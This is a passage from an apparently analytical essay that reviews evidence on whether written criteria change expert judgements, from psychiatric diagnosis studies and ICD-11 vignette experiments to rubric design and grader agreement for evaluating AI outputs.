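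Kappa was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 0.85). The researchers were impressed by this figure and concluded that the criteria were irrelevant to clinical opinion, because they had changed few diagnoses. But in their table, 27 of 144 patients, or 19 per cent, moved to a different diagnostic group. The table omits two patients whom a resident had diagnosed but who did not meet the criteria for any disorder. They arguably count as changes too, which would bring the total to 29 of 146, or 20 per cent.

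The two studies therefore agree fairly well when both are measured by the share of individual diagnoses that changed. Residents changed about 19 per cent of diagnoses in the earlier study and 29 per cent in the later one. If each patient counts as an independent observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 22 points, and allowing for residents' personal habits would widen it. Some of the difference also comes from the mix of patients. The earlier study included 14 patients with neurodevelopmental disorders, and none of their diagnoses changed. If residents in the later study had changed each kind of diagnosis as often as those in the earlier one, they would have changed about 24 per cent overall.

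Schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses were again more stable than depression diagnoses in the earlier study (four of 36 changed, compared with five of 17), though the difference was smaller. In each study, three patients' diagnoses changed from depression to bipolar disorder and one changed the other way. One would expect this if the checklist reminded residents to consider past manic episodes, whereas random changes should go in both directions about equally. But with only eight such patients across the two studies, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 29 per cent of the time.

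Rocha Neto and colleagues found in 2024 that women changed their diagnoses significantly more often than men. They do not give the rates, but if every resident reviewed five patients, the published test statistic fits only one split, in which women changed 17 of 40 diagnoses and men changed eight of 45. The researchers suspect that men were more reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they had already invested in. The difference looks less secure beside the earlier study, in which the three women changed only 19 per cent of their diagnoses, about the same as the men in the later one (18 per cent). The later study had only eight women and nine men, so a few unusually flexible or stubborn residents could have produced the whole difference.

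### How much of the change came from the criteria

Neither study had a group of residents who reviewed their patients again without the criteria. Some diagnoses would have changed anyway, just as people reverse some of their preferences between AI answers when they read them again.

Another study from the same clinic gives a rough idea of how many diagnoses change when a new doctor reassesses a patient without a structured interview. Rocha Neto, Telles-Correia and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Standard Diagnostic Assessment reliability in psychiatry*, compared 739 pairs of diagnoses from before and after such a handover and found a kappa of 0.70. That falls between the 0.63 and 0.77 for residents who checked their own diagnoses against the criteria. Diagnoses also change between repeated structured interviews, for which epocrates' *Repeat psychiatric interviews often shift diagnoses within days*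 (2026) reports overall agreement of 0.69.

Given these figures, much of the change in the residents' diagnoses may have had nothing to do with the criteria. But the figures are a poor substitute for a comparison group. A doctor would probably agree with her own earlier diagnosis more often than with a colleague's. On the other hand, the researchers think new doctors tended to keep the last diagnosis they saw, which would have raised the 0.70.

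If residents who only reread their files would have changed 20 per cent of diagnoses, the criteria would account for a net nine of the 29 percentage points. A study would need roughly 290 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 30 per cent, and more if each resident reviewed several patients. The 2024 study had 85 patients in all, so it would have been too small to have that chance even with a comparison group.

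Other features of the study could have hidden an effect of the criteria. The residents were reviewing their own diagnoses, and had probably been treating many of the patients based on them for months. Changing a diagnosis might mean accepting that a patient had been taking the wrong drug. Four of the residents also belonged to the research team, which expected no significant change. The setting may have pushed the other residents toward changing their diagnoses, because a course on diagnostic bias encourages people to find mistakes.

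Rocha Neto and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how closely the residents followed the instructions. A resident confident that a patient has schizophrenia might only glance at the list. If residents had properly checked only 51 of the 85 patients and left the other diagnoses unchanged, the 25 changes would be 49 per cent of those checked. The researchers cite evidence that female doctors are more likely to follow guidelines, so uneven effort might also explain the difference between women and men.

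The diagnoses that stayed the same are also hard to interpret. A resident who had already decided on depression might have read an ambiguous symptom as meeting the criteria, which would be relabelling. But Rocha Neto and colleagues suggested in 2022 that residents had absorbed the criteria during training, so their picture of a typical depressed patient already included them. Residents checking the list would then confirm most of their diagnoses without having to interpret symptoms to fit. If this is right, the criteria had their main effect years earlier, and a before-and-after study of trained doctors would miss it. To detect it, researchers would have to start with people who had not yet learned the criteria.

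Both studies also probably failed to measure residents' opinions. The second diagnosis was the result of applying the criteria, so it is closer to a rubric total than to an overall judgement. A resident may have complied with the exercise by recording bipolar disorder because the patient met the criteria, while still believing that the patient was depressed. The researchers did not separately ask what residents believed after using the checklist. They also do not report whether anyone changed a prescription, which would be better evidence that a resident had changed her mind.

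A similar study of AI outputs would have graders give each output an overall verdict, later apply a rubric to it, and then give a new overall verdict separate from the rubric total. It would also need a group that only rereads, which the Rio studies lacked. The researchers would compare the share of individual verdicts that changed in each group, not just the number of passes and fails.

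## Clinicians' verdicts compared with the criteria they are supposed to use

Psychiatrists and psychologists usually record a diagnosis but not how they reached it. The trainees in Rio de Janeiro skipped the checklist, and other clinicians probably do too. To study how clinicians reach diagnoses, researchers have asked them for a diagnosis and a rating of each criterion, then checked whether the diagnosis matched the ratings. They have also randomly assigned clinicians to use different criteria for the same written cases.

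### Diagnoses that don't follow from the clinician's own ratings

In an early study by Morey and Ochoa (1989), clinicians diagnosed patients with personality disorders and also rated them on the criteria in the diagnostic manual DSM-III. The researchers applied the manual's rules to these ratings to work out which diagnosis each clinician should have given, and found that it often differed from the one the clinician gave. Blashfield and Herkov (1996) got a similar result with the next version of the manual. *An Investigation of Adherence to Diagnostic Criteria, Revisited* (Morey and Benson, 2016) did too, using DSM-IV and a national sample of 337 clinicians. The clinicians' diagnoses matched their own criterion ratings only about as well as two clinicians' diagnoses usually match each other.

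That is weak agreement for two judgements by the same person about the same patient. The match would have been nearly perfect if clinicians had worked out the diagnosis from the criteria, or if they had chosen a diagnosis first and then ticked enough criteria to support it. The mismatch is therefore evidence that they did neither consistently.

A mismatch between a clinician's diagnosis and the criteria they marked is not conclusive evidence against either, because a small difference in one rating can change the result of a counting rule. Borderline personality disorder requires five of nine criteria. A clinician who sees four clear ones and a doubtful fifth might diagnose the disorder but mark the fifth as absent. Some clinicians may also have ticked the wrong criteria when trying to support their diagnosis. In *Face validity of the DSM-III-R personality disorders*, psychiatrists and psychologists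 received all 142 criteria in scrambled order, and the average clinician assigned only 66 per cent of them to the right disorder.

Another difficulty is that only the clinician had examined the patient, so nobody could check her ratings. Bruchmüller, Margraf and Schneider avoided this problem in a 2012 study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by writing the cases themselves. They sent German child therapists a description of a child who either met the criteria for ADHD or fell short of them. About 17 per cent of the therapists whose case fell short diagnosed ADHD anyway. Therapists also diagnosed it about twice as often when the child was a boy. The criteria don't mention sex, but the typical child with ADHD is a boy, so we would expect this difference if therapists were comparing the case with a prototype.

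Clinicians also miss diagnoses because they haven't asked about the symptoms. In the American MIDAS project, researchers using a structured interview diagnosed borderline personality disorder much more often than clinicians who interviewed patients in their own way. When clinicians received the findings of the structured interview, they diagnosed the disorder more often too. But those findings gave them new facts about the patient, so the increase doesn't show that criteria changed how they judged facts they already had.

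### The same cases under two manuals

Written cases solve this problem because they give every clinician the same facts. While the World Health Organization was preparing ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10, it tested the draft with its Global Clinical Practice Network, an international group of clinicians who take part in online studies. Researchers randomly assigned each clinician either the ICD-10 or the draft ICD-11 guidelines and asked them to diagnose two cases.

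*The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11* (Claudino, Pike and colleagues, 2019) analysed the answers of 2,288 clinicians, who did not know which manual they were using. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Judgments Using ICD-11 vs. ICD-10 Diagnostic Guidelines* (Kogan, Stein and colleagues, 2020) did the same with 1,717 clinicians and a different set of disorders. The table shows how often clinicians chose a diagnosis the researchers counted as correct under the manual those clinicians were given.

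| Written case | ICD-10 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Body dysmorphic disorder (preoccupation with a supposed flaw in one's appearance) | 31.6% | 84.8% |
| Avoidant-restrictive food intake disorder (eating too little, but not from worry about weight) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Bulimia in a patient with obesity | 69.3% | 88.5% |
| Anorexia | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Hypochondriasis | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| No disorder, but unusual eating habits | 79.6% | 78.4% |

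The new manual, ICD-11, made the most difference to diagnoses of body dysmorphic disorder, but this may be weak evidence of how clinicians judged the patient. ICD-11 lists the disorder under its own name, while ICD-10 treats it as a form of hypochondriasis. A clinician could see the same problem under either manual but not know how to classify it in ICD-10. More than a third of those using ICD-10 chose obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or a variant of it. Avoidant-restrictive food intake disorder is also new in ICD-11. The researchers accepted any of four ICD-10 diagnoses for it, and clinicians' answers were spread across all four.

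Bulimia is in both manuals, so a new name can't explain its result, and neither manual makes the diagnosis depend on weight. Yet clinicians using ICD-10 correctly diagnosed a bulimic patient of normal weight 83.3 per cent of the time and one with obesity only 69.3 per cent of the time. With ICD-11, the figures were 90.2 and 88.5 per cent. Perhaps clinicians expect bulimic patients to be fairly slim, and the new guidelines helped them rely less on that expectation. ICD-11's new category for binge eating without regular purging may also have made it clearer that a patient who purges should be diagnosed with bulimia.

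### Wording that clinicians ignored or misread

Some changes in wording affected only some of the clinicians. Under the ICD-11 draft, clinicians were supposed to keep diagnosing anorexia until the patient had been stably recovered for a year. Claudino and colleagues tested this with two cases that differed mainly in whether the patient had been back at a healthy weight for less than a year or for longer. Of the clinicians using the draft, 84.6 per cent diagnosed anorexia in the patient with the shorter recovery and 53.1 per cent in the patient with the longer one. Each clinician read both cases, so at least 31.5 per cent distinguished between them as the rule required. But more than half still diagnosed anorexia in a patient who, according to the rule, no longer had it.

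The draft also said that a binge could count towards bulimia even if only the patient thought it was large. Among clinicians using ICD-11, 84.3 per cent diagnosed bulimia when the binges were objectively large, but only 61.4 per cent did so when they were not. Some clinicians still seem to have been influenced by the old size requirement, which the draft had dropped, or by their own picture of a typical binge. Claudino and colleagues claim in their abstract that ICD-11 improved accuracy for every eating disorder tested, which is too strong because several of their comparisons showed no reliable difference.

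Changing a definition can also have unintended effects. ICD-10 limits compulsions to visible behaviour, such as repeated hand-washing, while ICD-11 includes mental acts, such as silently repeating a prayer. Kogan and colleagues found that the wider definition made no difference for a patient with OCD whose rituals were all mental, because clinicians using ICD-10 already recognised the disorder. But it seems to have led more clinicians to wrongly diagnose a patient with generalised anxiety disorder as having OCD or a related disorder (54.2 per cent of those using ICD-11, compared with 37.5 per cent of those using ICD-10). Follow-up questions showed that clinicians had mistaken ordinary reassurance-seeking for a compulsion.

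The criteria seem to change how people interpret the same behaviour, but the statistical evidence is modest. Only about 190 clinicians read this pair of cases, and the p-value was 0.03. Kogan and colleagues compared the manuals on 18 case presentations, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05.

The earliest of these experiments, *Disorders specifically associated with stress* (Keeley, Reed and colleagues, 2016), had 1,738 participants and eight comparisons. According to a summary by the network (GCPN), clinicians could recognise two new diagnoses, complex post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and prolonged grief disorder. But they tended to diagnose complex PTSD whenever the trauma had been severe or long-lasting, even if the patient lacked the additional required symptoms. Patients with complex PTSD have often been through such traumas, so clinicians may again have been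 judging by resemblance.

The clinicians also had trouble with a new requirement that patients with PTSD re-experience the trauma as though it were happening now. The draft described the thoughts involved but not the feelings, an omission the organisers later corrected. The clinicians may have been willing to follow the criterion but unsure what it meant.

### People with no disorder

Clinicians had particular difficulty with cases that called for no diagnosis. In Keeley and colleagues' experiment, clinicians from 76 countries had some difficulty telling prolonged grief disorder from normal bereavement, according to the GCPN's summary. *Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* cites the experiment as confirmation that they could accurately diagnose the disorder, which is true of cases where it was present. In *Mental health professionals' use of the ICD-11 classification of impulse control disorders*,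 which tested 1,090 clinicians, ICD-11 did better than ICD-10 in most of the eleven comparisons, but in only a minority for people who were merely very keen on an activity such as gaming.

Kogan and colleagues describe a case that suggests why. A person disliked a feature of their body but was not persistently preoccupied with it. Of the clinicians using the ICD-11 draft, 20.8 per cent diagnosed body dysmorphic disorder, while 8.5 per cent of those using ICD-10 gave the equivalent diagnosis. The researchers call the difference in accuracy significant in their results but not significant in their discussion. ICD-10 requires the patient to have refused reassurance from several doctors, which is easy to check. The ICD-11 draft relied more on whether the preoccupation was serious, and clinicians took a single avoided social occasion as a sign that it was. The final version requires repeated avoidance.

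A third of Kogan and colleagues' participants saw eight slides on why ICD-11 now groups these disorders together and answered questions to check that they had understood. They were no more accurate than the other participants who used ICD-11.

### How far the experiments bear on rubrics

These experiments are the strongest clinical evidence that written criteria affect verdicts, because the cases were identical and clinicians were randomly assigned to a manual. But the researchers told clinicians to apply the guidelines, so some may have complied without agreeing. Like Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two kinds of rubric, these experiments also had no group without criteria. They therefore measure the effect of replacing one set of criteria with another, which may be smaller than the effect of introducing criteria for the first time.

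These studies may underestimate even that effect, because the participants assigned to the ICD-11 draft had to set aside habits that the others could keep. Participants had about 14 years of experience on average in Claudino and colleagues' study and about 15.5 in Kogan and colleagues', all of it from before the World Health Organization approved ICD-11 in 2019.

One step in Claudino and colleagues' procedure comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. After choosing a diagnosis, clinicians saw its essential features one at a time, said whether the patient had each, and could then change their answer. The share who changed it would show how often going through the criteria affects a verdict, although the study would still need a comparison group that only reread the case. The share would also understate the effect, because the clinicians had already read the guidelines before first answering.

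### Impairment rated overall and scored by parts

For *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence*, Clark, Ro and colleagues (2024) collected overall and itemised judgements from the same interviewers. DSM-5 contains two models of personality disorder. The main model lists criteria for ten separate disorders. Under the alternative model, clinicians judge whether a person's sense of self and relationships are at least moderately impaired, then identify the person's harmful traits.

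The participants were 305 psychiatric outpatients and 302 people from the community who were not in treatment but had scored high on a screening test. Interviewers judged whether each person was moderately impaired overall, yes or no. They also rated each person from 0 to 4 in four areas: identity, self-direction, empathy and intimacy. A person reached the scored threshold with a rating of at least 2 in two or more areas. The interviewers judged 48.3 per cent of participants to be impaired overall, but only 38.1 per cent reached the scored threshold.

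Only five people reached the scored threshold without being rated impaired overall, while the published percentages imply that about 66 were rated impaired without reaching it. The overall and scored verdicts therefore matched for roughly 88 per cent of participants, with a kappa of about 0.76. Random errors should have split the mismatches more evenly. It looks more like the interviewers used a lower threshold for impairment than the scoring rule did. As with the two graders who had different pass marks, the interviewers might have ranked the participants in much the same order by either method.

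The scoring rule can also miss a serious problem in one area. Suppose a woman scores 4 for intimacy because she can't sustain any close relationship, and 1 in each of the other three areas. She doesn't meet the two-area rule, but an interviewer could reasonably call her moderately impaired overall. A man with two 2s and two 0s meets the rule, although his total is lower (4 compared with 7).

The interviewers did not simply fit the four ratings to their overall verdict, or they would have raised a score or two for those 66 people. The gap doesn't show which judgement came first or whether either changed the other. The interviewers had rated all the traditional criteria before they turned to the alternative model, so their overall rating was not a first impression. Clark and colleagues dealt with the gap by accepting either method as proof of impairment. On that basis, largely the same people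 had some personality disorder under both DSM-5 models, but the specific diagnoses matched less well.

Averaging over parts can lose information too. Mulay, Waugh and colleagues (2019), in *Borderline personality disorder diagnosis in a new key*, asked 20 experts how strongly each of the nine borderline criteria reflects each of 25 traits. The traits' averages over the nine criteria correlated highly with the profiles other clinicians had given for a whole borderline patient, but did not match them exactly. Three traits that the alternative model uses to diagnose the disorder, including fear of separation, averaged below the researchers' cut-off of 1.5 out of 3. This is partly because a trait that scores 3 on the abandonment criterion and 1 on the other eight averages only 1.2, even if it dominates the patient's life.

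### Westen's case for written prototypes

The American psychologist Drew Westen argued from this kind of evidence that if clinicians diagnose by resemblance anyway, manuals should help them do it well. In his method, described in *Prototype diagnosis of psychiatric syndromes* (2012), a clinician reads a paragraph describing a typical patient with a disorder, then rates how closely her own patient matches it as a whole, from 1 (little or no match) to 5 (a textbook case). A 4 or 5 counts as a diagnosis, and a 3 means the patient has some important features of the disorder.

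Westen and his colleagues reported that clinicians using these descriptions agreed well with one another and found them more useful than lists of criteria. The method is also quicker than checking all 79 of DSM-IV's criteria for personality disorders, which few clinicians will do. It also avoids sharp cut-offs, where a diagnosis can depend on a single doubtful symptom.

Defenders of criteria replied that psychiatry had tried diagnosing by resemblance before 1980 and abandoned it because psychiatrists so often disagreed. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* calls DSM-III's focus on reliability a highly successful innovation that improved communication between clinicians and made research easier. The philosopher of psychiatry Jerome Wakefield objected that resemblance is also a poor guide to what is wrong with someone, since even children understand that an animal can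 look like one species and belong to another. For example, a recently bereaved person may closely resemble someone with depression without having it.

Westen's descriptions are much fuller than those in the early manuals, and the five-point scale lets clinicians record partial matches, so the history does not settle the question. The detailed shared text might improve agreement whether clinicians match patients to it as a whole or check it item by item. The ICD-11 experiments don't show that counting is better either, because many of the draft's requirements are flexible, with thresholds given as examples, such as binges "once a week or more over a period of at least 1 month".

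A Danish study, *Inter-rater agreement of comorbid DSM-IV personality disorders in substance abusers* (Hesse and Thylstrup, 2008), compares overall ratings with itemised ones, though it is not a fair test of Westen's method. Two clinicians rated each of 75 patients they were treating for drug problems. They scored all 79 DSM-IV criteria and also gave each of the ten personality disorders a single severity rating from 0 to 100.

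| Disorder | Correlation between clinicians: criterion totals | Correlation between clinicians: overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Narcissistic | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Obsessive-compulsive | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Borderline | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Dependent | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Average of all ten | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Clinicians agreed more closely on the criterion totals than on the overall scales for seven of the ten disorders. Some of this advantage would arise even if the criteria did not improve their judgement, because random errors partly cancel out when researchers add up several ratings. The overall scales also lacked a full written description, so clinicians had to rely on their own idea of, say, a dependent personality, and Westen would expect them to disagree.

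General impressions still influenced the scores, even though Hesse and Thylstrup had listed the criteria in random order to prevent this. Two clinicians' scores for paranoid personality disorder correlated at 0.45. A paranoid score correlated more strongly than that with the same clinician's score for a different disorder in 53 per cent of comparisons, but with another clinician's score for a different disorder in only 5 per cent. A clinician who gave a patient high scores for one disorder tended to give that patient high scores for others, while the other clinician often did not. A halo effect is the more obvious explanation, though the clinicians may have seen different sides of the patient.

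### Where diagnosis differs from grading AI outputs

A diagnosis can determine which drugs a patient takes, whether an insurer pays for treatment, or whether a child gets extra help at school. A therapist might diagnose ADHD in a child who falls just short of the criteria because she thinks the child needs that help. Her diagnosis would then be weak evidence of whether she believes the child has ADHD. People who grade AI outputs seldom have a comparable reason to depart from a rubric, though they may want to please whoever checks their work.

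Clinicians also learn more about a patient over time. If a patient diagnosed with depression later has a manic episode, the psychiatrist has good reason to change the diagnosis to bipolar disorder. Response to treatment and illness among relatives provide evidence too, although neither is decisive. In the ICD-11 experiments, by contrast, experts decided which diagnoses were correct, and those experts had helped to write the guidelines or the cases. The experiments therefore show whether clinicians used the guidelines as intended, but not whether patients would be better off.

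Some qualities of an AI answer can also be checked independently. A lawyer can look up the deadline for a tenant's claim, and a programmer can run code. But for tone or level of detail, graders' preferences are often the only standard available. If a rubric led graders to prefer shorter answers, researchers could show that their judgement had changed, but they would have to ask the people who use the answers whether it had improved.

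## Rubric design and agreement between graders

A rubric for the tenancy answer could have five criteria or fifty, and graders could tick each one or mark it out of five. Designers make such choices partly to get graders to agree. In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if graders score the criteria separately, the wording suits the task, and the rubric comes with sample answers or training. They did not think a rubric makes judgements valid by itself.

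Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, note that most of the assessments in that review still fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. *A review of rubric use in higher education* is more positive and reports that rubrics can lead graders to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways. The two reviews are compatible, because a rubric can improve agreement and still leave it too low to rely on.

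### How many criteria, and what kind of mark

A long rubric gives graders more chances to disagree, yet their totals may agree better, because errors on different criteria partly cancel out. If the criteria carry equal weight and vary equally, the correlation R between two graders' totals is

R = r(1 + (k − 1)a) / [r(1 + (k − 1)a) + (1 − r)(1 + (k − 1)b)]

where k is the number of criteria and r is the correlation between two graders' marks on one criterion. The other two terms are correlations across criteria: a for the real qualities of the answers, and b for one grader's errors. The formula assumes that the two graders' errors are independent of each other.

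Suppose r is 0.5 and a is 0.3. With 14 criteria and unrelated errors (b = 0), R is about 0.83, well above the 0.5 for one criterion. But if a halo effect links each grader's errors so that b is also 0.3, R is 0.5, and the other 13 criteria add nothing to agreement.

*Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) compared 14 yes-or-no criteria with four broad rating scales, using texts by 1,365 German pupils. One scale covered the whole text, and the others covered content, style and correctness. The scales were more reliable than most of the individual criteria. But a total can be much more reliable than its parts, so this doesn't mean that one overall score is more reliable than the total of the 14 criteria.

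Yes-or-no marks can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose Ben always scores clarity one point higher than Anna on a five-point scale, and Anna's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 4. They never give the same score. If the rubric instead asks whether an answer is clear, and both say yes to anything they would have given at least a 3, they disagree only about the answers Anna would have given a 2. They then agree 75 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.5, although neither has changed their opinion of any answer.

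Yes-or-no marks lose detail, since a barely clear answer and a very clear one get the same tick. Most graded rubrics use three to five levels as a compromise, according to HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency that advises on the quality of higher education. Some rubrics mix the two kinds of mark. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of chatbot conversations whose criteria include yes-or-no questions, graded scales and unordered categories. Percent agreement means something different for each kind, so an average across such a rubric is hard to interpret.

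### Descriptions of each level and sample answers

If a rubric lists only "clarity, 1 to 5", each grader has to decide what a 3 is. Describing each level should bring their scales closer together. I expect this to help most when graders would otherwise have to invent a scale, and some evidence from language models supports this.

For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected AI responses in 47 language varieties and had people rate them from 1 to 5. They then tested eight LLM judges with and without a detailed description of each score. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which is high only if a judge recognises all five levels well, including rare ones. When judges saw one response at a time, the descriptions raised macro-F1 by 4.3 points out of 100 on average, and by 10 points for GPT-4.1. When judges saw two responses side by side, the average gain was only about one point,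 perhaps because the other response already gave them a point of comparison.

The human raters had used the same descriptions, so the judges may just have picked up the raters' scale. Adding three graded examples to the descriptions raised macro-F1 by about four points on average, but the judges' accuracy at telling which of two responses people had rated higher, or whether the two had tied, rose by only 0.2 points. The examples, too, seem to have shown the judges where the raters drew the lines between scores, without making the judges much better at ranking the responses.

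Essay markers use sample essays as typical cases of each scoring level. A marker who compares a new essay with these samples is judging by resemblance even though she has a rubric, so the choice of samples matters. If every sample of a top essay is long, she may learn to reward length.

### Specific wording, penalties and training

A criterion written for one task, such as "states the deadline for a claim", is usually easier to apply than a general one, such as "is complete". But someone has to decide in advance what a complete answer contains, and graders who agree that an answer states the deadline may only be applying that person's opinion of completeness. Task-specific criteria also make scores harder to compare across tasks, because seven points on one rubric may be easier to earn than seven on another.

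Penalties can magnify a single disagreement. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth a point each and deducts five points for an invented fact. Two graders who disagree only about whether one claim is invented will give totals five points apart. Penalties can also hide disagreement when the rubric does not allow negative totals. If one grader's points add up to −1 and another's to −6, both report zero. Evidence on how penalties affect agreement is scarce, though penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results in the comparison of rubrics with pairwise choices.

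Training graders improves reliability less than its reputation suggests. Jönsson and Balan cite a later review by Brookhart and Chen, which found that rubrics can produce reliable scores if the criteria are clear and focused and the raters have enough training. But Schipolowski and Böhme note that in some studies training made only a small difference to reliability. Training can also take a lot of time. In Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues' *Marking the markers*, six academics describe spending three days marking 25 bioscience essays together. They found it valuable and enjoyable, but it took a combined 18 working days, which is too much for routine marking.

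Organisations can also raise agreement by choosing reliable graders, which is sensible but doesn't change anyone's judgement. Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, tested annotators before hiring them and filtered out unreliable ones.

Their pilot shows how hard it is to separate these influences. For responses meant to suit a local culture, ratings in five languages were within a point of each other 75 per cent of the time in the pilot and 84 per cent in the final dataset. Between the two, the researchers rewrote the prompts, clarified the guidelines and built a new annotation tool. Agreement in Italian still fell from 79 to 71 per cent.

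### Why studies of teachers' marking conflict

Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to grade the English of four 12-year-olds either analytically or holistically. The 13 teachers in the analytic group graded four assignments by each pupil over a semester and then gave each pupil an overall grade. The 11 in the holistic group received all 16 assignments at once and gave only the overall grades. The analytic group agreed on 66 per cent of overall grades (kappa 0.60), compared with 46 per cent (kappa 0.41) for the holistic group.

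"Analytic" here meant grading each assignment separately, not each criterion, so this result is not direct support for rubrics with separate criteria. Both groups were supposed to apply the same national grading criteria. Teachers in each group ranked the pupils almost identically, with average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94, so most of the gain seems to have come from where they drew the boundaries between grades.

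In *Analytic or holistic*, Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021) repeated the comparison with 74 teachers of English or mathematics. The analytic groups agreed more in both subjects, though the difference was statistically significant only in English. When justifying their grades, teachers in the holistic groups referred to the criteria more often, while those in the analytic groups were much more likely to mention grade levels without naming any criteria.

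The teachers in the analytic groups may have averaged the grades they had already given. If a pupil has three Cs and a D, almost any teacher will give a C overall without thinking about the texts again. Agreement would then rise because teachers combined the grades in the same way, even if they thought less about the criteria when choosing the overall grade.

Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, reached a different conclusion. Over four years, two independent assessors scored each undergraduate essay, using a holistic description of the grades for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. Every assessor gave each essay both an overall score and an analytic score, and the two did not differ significantly, whichever description the assessor used. Experienced assessors came closer to the final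 grade than inexperienced ones.

We would expect similar scores if assessors fitted one score to the other. The result also compares two scores from the same person, which gives little evidence about whether two people agree. If Anna gives an essay 55 by both methods and Ben gives it 68 by both, the choice of method makes no difference to either person's score, but they are still 13 marks apart.

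The finding about experience depends on how the final grade was decided. Suppose a junior assessor gives an essay 60, a senior one gives it 70, and the department counts the senior mark twice. The final grade is about 67, so the senior assessor is closer to it even if the junior one judged the essay better. Experience was also not randomly assigned, and experienced assessors may differ in other ways, such as how well they know the course. The title's claim that experience "determines" reliability is therefore too strong.

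Experience alone does not ensure that graders agree. In Sollerman's *How Raters Differ*, six experienced teachers used shared rubrics to rate 74 students' oral work in mathematics. They seldom gave exactly the same score, and the differences were often systematic, with some teachers consistently scoring students higher than others did.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Outcome | Result |
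|---|---|---|---|
| Jönsson and Balan | Grading each assignment before the whole, or only the whole | Agreement between teachers | Higher with assignment grades |
| Jönsson and colleagues | The same, with more teachers and two subjects | Agreement between teachers | Higher with assignment grades, clearly so only in English |
| Schipolowski and Böhme | Fourteen yes-or-no criteria and broad scales | Reliability of each scale or criterion | Broad scales better than most single criteria |
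| Chamberlain and colleagues | Overall and analytic scores from the same assessors | Difference between the scores; closeness to the final grade | No clear difference; experienced assessors closer |

These studies compare different things, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. None included graders who worked without written criteria, so the studies cannot show how much agreement comes from having a rubric at all.

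### Agreement on AI outputs

The figures for AI outputs need the same care, because some are for human graders and others are for language models. MENLO's best-known figure, an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, is for human annotators. Their alpha was between 0.82 and 0.86 on each of four qualities: fluency, tone, local tone and local accuracy. Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle several graders and treat near misses as smaller disagreements. Each annotator gave a response a single score for one quality, so the figure measures agreement on those scores, not on yes-or-no criteria or rubric totals.

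MENLO's alpha of 0.84 is hard to reconcile with its finding that only 80 per cent of pairs of ratings were within a point of each other. If the other 20 per cent were at least two points apart, the average squared difference was at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, so two ratings picked at random would have an average squared difference of about 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. Alpha calculated from squared differences could then be no higher than 1 − 0.8/2.88, or about 0.72. MENLO may have used another version of alpha, or calculated the two figures from different sets of ratings.

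HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades AI answers to medical questions on criteria written by physicians. OpenAI tested its LLM judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its yes-or-no decisions on single criteria with physicians' decisions. The judge had a macro-F1 of 0.71, where guessing would give about 0.5, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This means that physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

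Experts can also agree on a rubric but disagree about whether an answer meets it. Independent experts checked the rubrics in PRBench, a 2025 benchmark of legal and financial tasks with 19,356 criteria. Such a check can show that lawyers think an answer should mention the time limit for a claim, but not whether they would all give the point to an answer that only warns the client "not to leave it too long".

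| Data | Who agreed with whom | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENLO | People with one another | One quality of a whole response, from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.84 |
| HealthBench | An LLM judge with physicians | Single yes-or-no criteria | Macro-F1 0.71 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Two LLM judges with each other | Single yes-or-no criteria | 78.5%, kappa 0.53 |

The rubrics in the table can't be ranked, because the tasks and statistics differ. None of the figures shows how closely people agree on a rubric total, or compares that with how closely they agree on an overall judgement. The TICK experiment, in which checklists brought people's scores closer together, is more relevant to that comparison.

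Splitting a rubric into smaller criteria does not always help a language model grade. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, had five models grade essays, biology answers, biology tasks carried out by AI agents, and responses to harmful requests. The models' scores were closer to experts' scores when they used one whole rubric than when they graded a tree of smaller criteria. The report recommends the single rubric as the default.

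Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with a baseline. But the baseline was a different, mostly older model that also used the single rubric, so this gain reflects the choice of model more than the design of the rubric. The comparison with smaller criteria is fairer, but the experts had scored the essays on a holistic scale from 1 to 6, which makes it easier for a model using the same scale to match them.

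### Agreeing about every part but not about the whole

Graders can agree on every criterion and still combine the marks differently. Suppose Anna and Ben grade two answers to the tenant from 0 to 5 on four criteria, and give identical marks. Answer A is accurate but curt and rather hard to follow. Answer B is friendly and clear but gets the law wrong.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% for accuracy |
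|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| Answer B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.75 | 2.70 |

B wins if the four criteria count equally, and A wins if accuracy counts for 70 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each. A wins whenever accuracy counts for more than 40 per cent and the other three criteria share the rest equally.

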